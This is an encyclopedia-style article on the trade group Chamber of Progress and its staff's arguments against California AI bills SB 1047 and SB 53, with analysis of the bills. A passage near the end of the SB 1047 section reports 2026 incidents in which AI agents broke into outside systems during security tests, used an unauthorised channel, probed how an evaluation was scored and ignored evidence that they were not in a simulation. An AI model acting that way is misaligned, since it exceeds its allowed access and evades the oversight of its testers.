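# Chamber of Progress policy staff and their public arguments on AI regulation

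## The organisation, its policy staff and their positions before 2024

Chamber of Progress is an American trade association that technology companies fund to argue for public policies. It describes itself as center-left. Adam Kovacevich, its chief executive and a former Google lobbyist, incorporated it in November 2020 and announced it in March 2021. According to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021), Kovacevich meant the group to work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change. He also meant it to cover the usual subjects of technology policy, such as competition and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. InfluenceWatch, a website critical of the group, describes its purpose more narrowly, as making the industry's case to Democratic lawmakers.

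### Funding and independence

Chamber of Progress calls the companies that fund it "corporate partners". Kouri Marshall, one of its regional directors, named Amazon, Apple and Google among them in a statement to a Minnesota House committee (*Testimony of Kouri Marshall*, 2023). GovTech's *Tech Lobby Pressures Newsom to Veto Social Media Bills* adds Meta and X. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta all develop AI, so a bill that makes AI development more expensive would raise costs for companies that fund the argument against the bill. The organisation does not disclose how much each partner gives.

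Chamber of Progress says that its partners have no "vote on or veto over" its positions, and that it keeps to its principles when partners disagree. The same words appear in its May 2023 press release, *Senate hearing with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman focuses on generative chatbots*, and in its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, as of April 2026.

Sarah Miller, then head of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, called Chamber of Progress an "astroturf group", meaning a corporate campaign presented as a popular one. Jane Chung of the consumer organisation Public Citizen called it a front group for corporate interests. In 2021 Politico obtained an email in which a Google employee asked colleagues to help fill a job at Chamber of Progress and mentioned "regular communication" between the two organisations.

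The statement and the criticism are compatible. A rule against vetoes governs the formal decision on a position but not which subjects staff take up, and people whose salaries depend on partners' money can guess what partners want without a vote. A better test is whether the organisation takes positions that go against its partners' interests or don't benefit them, and it has taken a few. In 2021 it supported a rise in corporate taxes. Chamber of Progress' *Other Resources*, a dated list of its filings up to July 2024, includes a letter supporting a Connecticut housing bill. But most of the list concerns services that technology companies sell, such as app stores, online marketplaces, self-driving taxis and car sharing, and the organisation's positions on these nearly always suit the sellers.

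Two older business groups have names similar to Chamber of Progress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce speaks for American business in general, and the California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, does so in Sacramento. Both lobby on AI separately from Chamber of Progress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) sent a letter to a Senate hearing on AI, dated one day before a quite different letter from Chamber of Progress. CalChamber (2026) put five AI proposals on its list of bills it expects to raise the cost of living. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed CalChamber and Chamber of Progress separately among the opponents of SB 1154, a bill on pricing algorithms.

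### The staff who speak on AI

Todd O'Boyle works on technology policy and signed the Chamber of Progress (2024) letter opposing SB 1047, California's bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Robert Singleton has been director of policy and public affairs for California and the Western U.S. He also testified in Minnesota, according to the state's House of Representatives, against a bill to stop platforms from letting generative AI systems scrape users' posts without consent. Jess Miers worked on law and had left for the University of Akron by September 2024.

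Before O'Boyle, Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi usually signed the AI letters. He was Senior Director for Technology Policy in May 2023 and Vice President by that September. Regional directors also worked on AI bills. Marshall, who covered the central states, handled Colorado's SB 24-205, an AI discrimination bill that Chamber of Progress (2024) asked a Senate committee to reject. Brianna January, director for the Northeast, wrote against a similar Maryland bill in 2025 and attached an estimate of its cost to developers. Vidushi Dyall was Director of Legal Analysis in April 2026, according to the National Law Review profile.

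### How a California bill moves, and what staff file on the way

A California bill starts in either the Assembly or the Senate and goes first to a policy committee such as Judiciary. Interest groups write to the committee's chair beforehand, and committee staff name the main supporters and opponents in a public analysis. Chamber of Progress argues most often through these committee letters. Each is a page or more about one bill, with the request to oppose or support the bill near the top and a staff member's name and title at the end. A letter addresses the version of the bill then before the committee, so its objections may concern a clause that a later amendment removed.

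The hearing follows the letter. In CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), a transcript from that July, the chair allows two witnesses on each side and gives them two minutes each. A year earlier, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2023), witnesses had three minutes, and additional supporters could give only their name, affiliation and position. Two minutes is about 300 words, so oral testimony covers one or two arguments from the letter and seldom includes any evidence for them.

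A bill that would cost the state money must also pass the house's Appropriations Committee, which can kill it by holding it. On one day in May 2022, fiscal committees stopped ten bills that CalChamber opposed, by its own count. Bills that clear committee go to a vote of the full house and, if passed, through the same stages in the other house. In 2022 the session ended on August 31, and the governor had until September 30 to sign or veto the last bills (CalChamber 2022). Most signed bills take effect the following January 1.

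Once a bill nears the governor, letters about it start to come from coalitions, address the governor alone and ask for a veto, and press releases go out with them. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) is an example, released on August 28, before the Assembly had voted on SB 1047.

Two other forms have no fixed place in this sequence. The organisation submits regulatory comments when a federal agency asks for views. In March 2024, for example, it told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration to allow both open and closed AI models. The other form, op-eds and quotations in the press, is the least technical of the forms and the one most readers see.

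### Algorithms and biometrics in 2022

Chamber of Progress was arguing about automated systems before ChatGPT existed. On March 23, 2022, it recorded a filing on Minnesota's SF 3933, which it labelled an "anti-algorithms bill", along with filings on app stores in Louisiana and Rhode Island and on online marketplaces in Michigan. Its list of filings gives titles and dates but no signers.

SF 3933 would have barred social media platforms from using an algorithm to target other users' posts at minors with accounts. Senate counsel Priyanka Premo (2022) explained in *S.F. No. 3933* that a minor could sue for damages and a penalty of $1,000 per violation if the platform knew or should have known the user's age. Josh Golin (2022) supported the bill on behalf of Fairplay, a watchdog on marketing to children, in *Written Testimony of Josh Golin, Executive Director, Fairplay*. The bill cleared its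 committees within a week of Chamber of Progress's testimony and then died in the Senate, as LegiScan's *MN SF3933* (2022) shows.

The best guide to the organisation's reasoning is what Marshall told the Minnesota House a year later about HF 1503, another bill on algorithms that target children. Marshall argued that the bill would take away tools that platforms use to protect children. The same argument would have been only partly right about the 2022 bill, SF 3933, which exempted parental-control filters and algorithms intended to block access to harmful content. SF 3933 did not plainly exempt systems that move harmful posts down a feed without blocking them, or systems that pick out posts suited to a child's age.

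California's AB 2408 was the more elaborate bill. Republican Jordan Cunningham and Democrat Buffy Wicks wrote it to make platforms liable for addicting children. Chamber of Progress filed testimony on April 26, 2022, urging lawmakers to reject "anti-algorithm legislation", and its director of state and local policy, Tyler Smith, spoke at a committee hearing in May. *Bill To Punish Social Media Companies For Addictive Features For Minor Users* (Evan Symon, 2022) quotes Smith as arguing that the bill would push children off the services that had spent most on protecting them and onto more dangerous ones. The committee still approved the bill unanimously, and the Assembly passed it on May 23.

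The text gave Smith some support. AB 2408 applied only to companies with at least $100 million in yearly revenue, so a child who left a large platform might well land on one that the bill did not touch. But the argument assumes that large platforms would respond by shutting children out, and they had other options. By June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2408 (Cunningham)* (2022), a family had to prove three things:

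- that a design or feature was a substantial factor in the child's addiction and harm;
- that this outcome was reasonably foreseeable;
- that the child did become addicted and suffered harm as a result.

A platform that audited its features every quarter and promptly corrected the risky ones was exempt from the civil penalties, which could reach $25,000 per violation, with up to $250,000 more if the violation was knowing and willful. Private parties could still sue the platform for damages.

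"Anti-algorithm" was not a very good description of the June version either. The bill covered any addictive "design, feature, or affordance", which could include a recommendation algorithm, and committee staff cited Instagram's algorithmic Explore page as a concern. But the bill excluded liability for what users post and for anything that Section 230 or the First Amendment protects.

The third bill, SB 1189, dealt with biometric data such as fingerprints, voiceprints and the facial measurements used by recognition software. Under the version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1189 (Wieckowski)* (2022), a company needed a written release before collecting such data, had to destroy it on a schedule and could not sell it. Anyone whose data a company mishandled could sue for $100 to $1,000 per violation per day, or for actual damages if those were greater. The bill was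 modelled on a 2008 Illinois law that lets people sue without proving an injury. The main argument for it was that people cannot change their fingerprints after a leak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that co-sponsored the bill, and its allies argued that it would give people more control over highly sensitive information (EFF, 2022).

Chamber of Progress filed its opposition to these "biometrics restrictions" on May 18, 2022. It explained its reasons more fully the following February, when it wrote to a Maryland committee that a biometric privacy bill there put unworkable hurdles in front of businesses that use the technology to make their customers more secure (Chamber of Progress, 2023). Against SB 1189, this argument is strong only where a business cannot get a signed release, as when a shop scans faces at the door to spot known thieves. It is weak where the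 business can ask for consent, as a bank can when it offers to recognise a customer's voice, and it does not justify letting companies sell the data.

Neither California bill reached the governor. A committee held SB 1189 on May 19, the day after the organisation's filing, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2022). The Senate Appropriations Committee stopped AB 2408 on August 11, which Common Sense Media's *Statement on California's Social Media Liability Bill Failure to Pass* (2022) called "a big loss for kids and families". The University of San Diego, which houses the bill's other sponsor, the Children's Advocacy Institute, complained that the Senate had killed it without a public vote. How much Chamber of Progress influenced either outcome is unknown, because CalChamber also opposed both bills and led a coalition against SB 1189, and committees don't have to give reasons for holding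 a bill.

### The letters to Congress in 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and several senators were interested in licensing AI tools. The official hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.*, includes a letter from Chamber of Progress, dated the same day and signed by Bagchi.

Much of that letter from Chamber of Progress (2023) lists benefits of AI, including fraud detection, diagnostic imaging, drug discovery and a model that predicts which coronavirus variants will spread. The letter ends with requests for regulation. Bagchi wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law because AI development depends on vast amounts of data. Without such a law, Bagchi argued, developers face a patchwork of state rules, and people in states without such rules have no protection. Bagchi also raised discrimination, citing software that predicts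 reoffending and disadvantages Black defendants seeking bail, and hiring tools biased against women. In November 2022 Bagchi had urged the Federal Trade Commission to make companies assess the risks of their algorithms, address the foreseeable ones and reduce any bias they found. In the 2023 letter, Bagchi asked Congress to consider similar rules, along with "rights to cure" (a chance to fix a violation before any penalty) and safe harbors for developers who test their systems for bias.

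These are substantial duties, but the letter is still compatible with the organisation's later opposition to the Colorado and Maryland discrimination bills. It proposed federal rules, with protections for companies, and did not specify who should be able to sue or how large the penalties should be. The industry has often objected to state bills over those details.

A second letter followed on June 16, addressed to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Chamber of Progress (2023) signed it with Engine, which represents start-ups, and the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council. The three groups noted that Congress had held eight hearings on AI in three months and that no witness that year had come from a small AI business. They argued that a federal licence for AI software would be easy for the largest firms to obtain but would ruin small ones, and that a pause in development would protect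 the firms already ahead. In September, when Senator Chuck Schumer announced the guests for a forum on AI, Bagchi (2023) praised a list that ranged from Meta and Microsoft to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The argument about small firms is sound, because applying for a licence costs roughly the same whatever the applicant's size and so burdens the smallest most. But a legislature can meet the objection by regulating only the largest systems, as the next state bills were meant to do. They targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since capability is hard to measure before a model exists, such laws usually define the frontier by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold became 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about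 116 days of continuous work to reach it. Very few of the businesses the June letter referred to could afford that, though many of them build their products on a model from a company that can.

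## The campaign against California's SB 1047, March to September 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before it reached the governor, according to the dates in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). An objection that applied to the bill in March might no longer apply by August, so each one has to be read against the version of the bill current at the time.

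The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform as well as such a model. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability. One such capability was helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other listed harms were $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed on its own, and threats of similar severity. A developer that made the finding certified it under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make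 it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training.

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that passed in August had no such finding and held every covered developer to the same standard.

| | Text of February 7 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost |
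| Standard | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harm |
| Formal statement | Safety finding certified under penalty of perjury | Annual statement of compliance, with no perjury clause |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Fine-tuned copies | Exempt from most duties | A new covered model from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the tuning cost over $10 million |
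| Civil penalty | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

### O'Boyle's letter of March 11

Todd O'Boyle wrote a letter for Chamber of Progress (2024) about the bill's February text, nine days before the first amendments. He objected that the bill regulated the developers of frontier models instead of "problematic users, or even problematic applications".

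That description stayed accurate to the end. Whether it is a good objection depends on the harm. Punishing misuse works when the state can catch the culprit and the threat of punishment deters. Someone planning mass murder already faces the heaviest penalties, and if a model causes harm on its own, there is no misuser to punish. Even without SB 1047, California law made people liable for injuries caused by their own lack of ordinary care. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* argued on this ground that the bill largely clarified a duty developers already had. The bill did add a requirement for plans, tests and audits before any harm occurred, and the objection is really to that requirement.

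O'Boyle next complained that a positive safety determination "appears effectively impossible", because developers would have to make it before anyone could know what the model could do. The letter concluded that this would halt the development of covered models. The premise is good, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Staff answered the same argument from CalChamber's coalition in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The bill required developers to determine whether they could make the finding. Those that could not were free to train under the safeguards, and staff expected most developers to do so. The bill did forbid training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe would remain, but a developer could meet that test without ruling out catastrophe altogether.

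In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) called it confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". The committee removed the clause that O'Boyle had attacked, by then called the "limited duty exemption". This made the bill stricter, since every developer of a covered model now had to write a protocol and assess the model's risks.

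The letter also said that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", including harm from other people's changes to a model. The clause it quoted as evidence was narrower. It defined a hazardous capability to include one that appeared only after modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities", which describes outside testers, not customers. But another clause supported the complaint by requiring a developer, before releasing a model without a safety finding, to put in place reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from making a derivative that caused a catastrophe.

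The strongest objection in O'Boyle's letter is to this responsibility. Later versions of the bill kept much of the responsibility, and the Assembly committee's staff doubted that developers could meet it. By June, the bill held the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 operations to tune it. Staff cited a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text) for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI said that 50 to 100 examples were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, which staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. The original training was therefore about 65 million times larger than the amount of tuning that might matter, so a developer would have to anticipate a huge range of possible changes.

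O'Boyle argued that the bill harmed competition by exempting derivative models, those made by copying or modifying an existing model or combining it with other software. O'Boyle wrote that the exemption favored the largest incumbents' models, and whatever people built on them, over new models, and that no rationale for it was possible. One fairly obvious rationale is that most of what a modified copy can do comes from the original training, and the original developer has already had to assess that. The exemption was also open to everyone, and a start-up is far more likely to adapt an existing model than to train a frontier model. Wiener replied that the duties applied only to a handful of developers whose models cost more than $100 million, and that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have "zero new duties". O'Boyle's point does apply to a new company rich enough to train a frontier model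 from scratch, which would have faced costs that a rival adapting someone else's model avoided.

The letter did not mention a loophole in the exemption that helped incumbents. The definition of a derivative included unmodified copies and did not specify who had to own them, so a developer could train a model, copy it onto other machines and claim the exemption for the copy. The Assembly committee closed the loophole in June.

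O'Boyle praised one part of the bill, CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for AI research. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account by a supporter, credits the idea to Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. By August the bill provided only for a framework for creating the cluster. Chamber of Progress and its allies complained about this reduction. Their complaint was partly fair, although even the February version of the CalCompute provision would have taken effect only if a later budget funded it.

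### Perjury and free speech

Chamber of Progress' undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, quotes a phrase about hazardous capabilities from the bill's June 5 text. The Assembly committee's amendments removed that phrase later in June. Chamber of Progress warned on the page that the bill forced developers to imagine every bad outcome of anyone using their models, and that those who failed could face a perjury charge and up to four years in prison.

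California's Penal Code defines perjury as willfully stating, under oath or penalty of perjury, something one knows to be false. That would not normally cover a developer that tested a model carefully and wrongly believed it safe. Another section treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a known falsehood, so an executive who certified a model without checking would have run a real risk of perjury. But the certification did not require certainty. The February version concerned what a developer could "reasonably exclude", and the June version what it could give "reasonable assurance" of. From March 20 the bill treated a developer that made a good-faith error as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The page was also wrong that every developer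 of a covered model had to affirm that it was safe, because only those seeking the exemption did.

To illustrate the danger, the page used an example from Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center. An attacker with poor English asks a chatbot for a professional-sounding email and uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant, and the chatbot's developer is then investigated for perjury. But the June 5 text counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model, and a much smaller model or a fluent accomplice could write that email.

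The page also argued that code is speech and that the bill was therefore a prior restraint. It cited *Reno v. ACLU* and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, Supreme Court cases that protected online communication and video games. *Bernstein*, which Jess Miers cited in a later article, is a closer precedent. In that case, a programmer challenged export controls on encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled for the programmer in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. SB 1047 did not require a licence to publish a model, which weakens the prior restraint argument. But it did prohibit releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. If the bill had not been vetoed, a developer that wanted to publish its model's weights could have challenged that clause in court with some hope of success.

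The page quoted an analysis of the bill by Miers, who was then still the organisation's legal counsel. She wrote that developers of new models would have to invest heavily in compliance "long before determining the viability of their products". This is true of any rule that applies before release. By June 5, though, the bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million on computing for a single model, and a safety plan and a set of tests would add modestly to that expense.

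### The August amendments and the coalition letter

The perjury argument no longer applied after August, when legislators removed the perjury clause at the appropriations stage. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill and writes as thezvi, listed the changes from that stage, many of them along lines that the AI company Anthropic had suggested. Legislators also removed a proposed state agency called the Frontier Model Division and a rule on uniform pricing. They replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with reasonable care, limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger, and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning.

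Eight groups, including Chamber of Progress, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 27, according to Pluribus News' *Tech coalition presses Newsom to reject AI regulation bill*. Their letter, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), acknowledged that the bill's supporters had accepted several amendments in good faith, but said the "fundamental problem" remained because the bill still regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The letter did not mention perjury. O'Boyle also signed an *Open Letter* calling for a veto, alongside engineers, academics and investors.

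The coalition's one new technical complaint was that the $100 million threshold depended on "average market prices of cloud compute", which would be hard to establish because large buyers negotiate private discounts. That is a fair point for developers whose costs are close to the threshold, but most would be far from it, and the bill let developers make the calculation themselves as long as it was reasonable. In its letter, the coalition also worried that a state agency could redefine "covered model". Starting in 2027, the agency could change the number of operations in the definition, but it could not lower the dollar amount.

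### Who would answer for a fine-tuned model

Suppose a large company spends $250 million on 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model and releases its weights for anyone to download. A start-up then spends $200,000 on 10^23 operations to fine-tune it to answer legal questions.

Under the February text, the start-up's product was a derivative model, so the start-up did not have to make a safety finding or file a certification. The original company might still have imposed conditions on it, because a company that released a model without a safety finding had to set reasonable requirements for those who built on it.

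Under the final text, the start-up was not a "developer", because its tuning fell far short of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. SB 1047 required no protocol, audit or statement from it, and it owed only the ordinary care that existing law already required. The original company had to provide all three, and its protocol had to cover the risk that other people's modifications would make the model dangerous. It did not have to be able to shut down the start-up's copy, because the shutdown rule covered only copies it controlled. It also did not have to keep the weights private. The supporters' explainer *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* had said that developers could release covered models openly once they had tested them and reasonably found no highly hazardous capabilities.

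If someone used the start-up's version to cause a catastrophe, the attorney general could sue the original company for failing to take reasonable care. The penalty for a first violation would be up to $25 million, a tenth of the original model's computing cost, and the court could also award damages. If the start-up had exceeded both fine-tuning thresholds, it would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on the full set of duties.

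Mowshowitz read the bill as making the original developer responsible for every fine-tune below the thresholds. But the bill's final definition of a "covered model derivative" included a fine-tuned copy only if the tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excluded the $200,000 version, unless it counted as a copy "combined with other software". The original company would still have had to test for the effects of fine-tuning, and it could still have been liable if its own model had materially enabled the harm. The drafting slip therefore probably mattered less than it appears to, but a court might have had to resolve it.

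Miers, by then at the University of Akron, described this arrangement very differently in *SB 1047*, a Techdirt article published while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. She argued that the bill put "undue burdens on developers of derivative models" by making them assess safety every time they updated a model. O'Boyle had complained in March that the bill favoured derivative models, and the campaign page that quoted Miers's earlier analysis had said the same. The amendments explain only a little of the difference, since the only fine-tunes they brought under the bill were the very largest. O'Boyle's description was correct for nearly all start-ups. Miers argued more convincingly that large companies might stop allowing other people to change their models because they would be liable for the changes.

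The article makes two factual errors. It calls BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a covered model. The larger version of BERT has about 340 million parameters and processed about 130 billion tokens in training, counting repeats. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, a common way to estimate training compute, gives roughly 3 × 10^20 operations. The bill's threshold was more than 300,000 times higher, and Assembly committee staff had written in June that it was about ten times higher than the compute used to train any existing model. The article also says that developers must first decide whether they can make a positive safety determination, but the bill had not included that step since June.

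Miers also predicted that cheaper computing would bring smaller developers under the bill within five to ten years. The $100 million minimum would have had the opposite effect, because once prices fell enough for 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million, the bill would no longer have covered a model of that size.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

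Newsom's point about settings resembles O'Boyle's complaint that the bill ignored "problematic applications", and his call for evidence is somewhat like O'Boyle's complaint about speculation. But Newsom's main reason for the veto was his fear that the bill would miss dangerous small models, an argument CalChamber's coalition had made in the spring. Chamber of Progress staff had not pressed that argument, and had instead said that the bill would burden the makers of large models. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Flash Update*, he said that a "California-only" approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". This left room for a narrower successor, SB 53.

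It is hard to say how much the campaign influenced Newsom. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill.

### "Science fiction" and the incidents of 2026

In his March letter, O'Boyle said the bill made developers plan for "machines run amok, computer models spun out of control" and other nightmares with "no basis in reality". In a statement that ABC News quoted, he said the bill had "more in common with Blade Runner or The Terminator than the real world". His organisation called the bill "based on science fiction fantasies of what AI could look like".

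The films are a poor guide to the bill, because most of the harms it listed could begin with a person, such as a terrorist who wants a weapon or a hacker who wants to attack a power grid. Only one required a model to act largely on its own. NetChoice's coalition letter was more accurate in saying that nobody had yet misused a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) to cause mass casualties. But it also cited research that such models cannot "learn independently or acquire new skills" as proof that they pose no existential threat. This argument was weaker, because a terrorist asking for instructions does not need the model to learn anything.

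In response to O'Boyle, Senate Judiciary Committee staff cited a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Staff also noted that leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their systems for biological and cybersecurity risks before release. Amazon, Google and Meta, all corporate partners of Chamber of Progress, were among those companies. Informed people evidently took the danger seriously, but that does not prove they were right. Wiener conceded that existing models did not have hazardous capabilities and rested his case on "warning signs" that much larger models might have them.

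Some of what O'Boyle dismissed has since happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described how hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that July. The agents had first communicated through an unauthorised channel, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on.

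"Computer models spun out of control" is a reasonable description of the Hugging Face break-in, so O'Boyle's claim was wrong about that kind of behaviour. But the incidents fell far short of the harms SB 1047 named, such as mass-casualty attacks or $500 million cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They were intrusions into computer systems that began in tests where people had set the models to hacking. They also do not show whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. They look more like the "safety incidents" that the final bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours. That duty applied only if an incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", and lawyers could have argued over whether these did.

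## California bills after SB 1047: support for AB 2355, opposition to SB 53

In August 2024, while Todd O'Boyle was campaigning against SB 1047, Robert Singleton endorsed another California AI bill for Chamber of Progress. AB 2355, by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, requires campaign committees to label political advertisements that contain images, sound or video generated or substantially altered by AI. Singleton said in a press release (Chamber of Progress, 2024) that the bill had "the makings of model AI legislation that other states could learn from". Singleton argued that candidates were using AI to reach more voters, and that with a label they could continue to do so while voters would know what they were looking at. Newsom signed the bill that September.

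AB 2355 fits the approach O'Boyle had recommended in March, because it regulates one use of AI and not the makers of models. It was also easy for a technology association to support, because campaigns have to add the label and so the law costs Google or Meta very little. It binds only committees that raise or spend money on elections, so it doesn't cover an anonymous person who posts a fake recording of a candidate.

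### What SB 53 requires

Scott Wiener's next bill on frontier models, SB 53, began in early 2025 as a short measure on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster that O'Boyle had praised. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked researchers to recommend a policy on frontier models, and they reported in June. Wiener then added disclosure rules drawn from their report, announcing them on July 9 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

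In its final form, SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For each new model, the developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks and report serious dangers or violations.

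Developers whose revenue, counted together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year have further duties:

- to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect unreleased models from theft;
- to follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days;
- to summarise, in each new model's report, their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played;
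- to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

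SB 53 holds companies to the promises in their own frameworks rather than setting a required level of safety for models, so a company that promises less takes on less liability. For example, if a company with $2 billion in revenue promised to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then released one untested, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

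### The organisation's letter

Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. CalChamber, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, another technology trade group, took the position "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if legislators made the changes they asked for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) printed the Chamber of Progress letter without a signer's name for a hearing on July 16. The letter makes four objections.

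The letter first calls the definition of catastrophic risk vague and says it lacks "clear and objective thresholds". But the definition in the July text had two numerical thresholds, requiring either more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It did not specify how likely the harm had to be, and lawyers could argue about the phrase "foreseeable and material". The letter was also right that a model's evasion of human control is hard to define without technical criteria, which the final law still lacks.

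The letter's second objection, to "an arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold" for deciding "eligibility for protections", was out of date, since the July 8 text used 10^26 operations and no dollar figure. The word "protections" suggests that the passage was written for the earlier whistleblower bill and not revised. The objection still partly applies to a threshold in operations, because a large model can be harmless and a smaller one dangerous, as Newsom had said in his veto message. The researchers he appointed thought compute worked best as a first filter.

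Chamber of Progress proposed a threshold based on a model's capabilities, the setting in which a company deploys it and its specific uses. Relying on capabilities is in tension with O'Boyle's complaint in 2024 that nobody can know what a model will be able to do before training it. A capability threshold could work for duties that begin at release, such as publishing a model report, but it would be much less useful for determining in advance whether a company needs a safety framework.

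The third objection was that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario", which would especially burden start-ups. O'Boyle had made nearly the same argument against SB 1047. But SB 53 concerned only catastrophic risks, and committee staff pointed out that it set no particular standards and that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they managed those risks. The bill's supporters said that training a model above the threshold would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. In July the committee proposed excluding developers with annual revenue below $100 million.

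The letter is most persuasive in its objection to publishing detailed reports, which it warned could show attackers where a model's safeguards were weak. It added that even a description of what a company had redacted might reveal something. The July text required "specific detail" about testing and cybersecurity, but it let companies redact material to protect security and trade secrets, and they had to describe a redaction only as far as they could without defeating its purpose. Later amendments simplified the disclosures and moved assessments of internally used models out of public view.

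### Liability and the "chilling signal"

Supporters of SB 53 could reply that it had dropped SB 1047's penalties for harm, which critics attacked in 2024. Under SB 53 the state can penalise a company for failing to publish, report or follow its own framework, which committee staff called "much more lenient". Lily Li, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *With SB 53 California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, also considered the penalties a significant change. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, saw the same change as a loss, with safety and liability provisions traded for passage after industry lobbying.

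The July letter nevertheless warned that companies might face "liability or investigation" over what a model might enable. Li gave this concern limited support, as she thought consumers might use a company's disclosures as evidence in lawsuits over unfair or deceptive trade practices. Such a suit would be more about the company's statements than about what its model might do, so a company that described its practices accurately would be at less risk.

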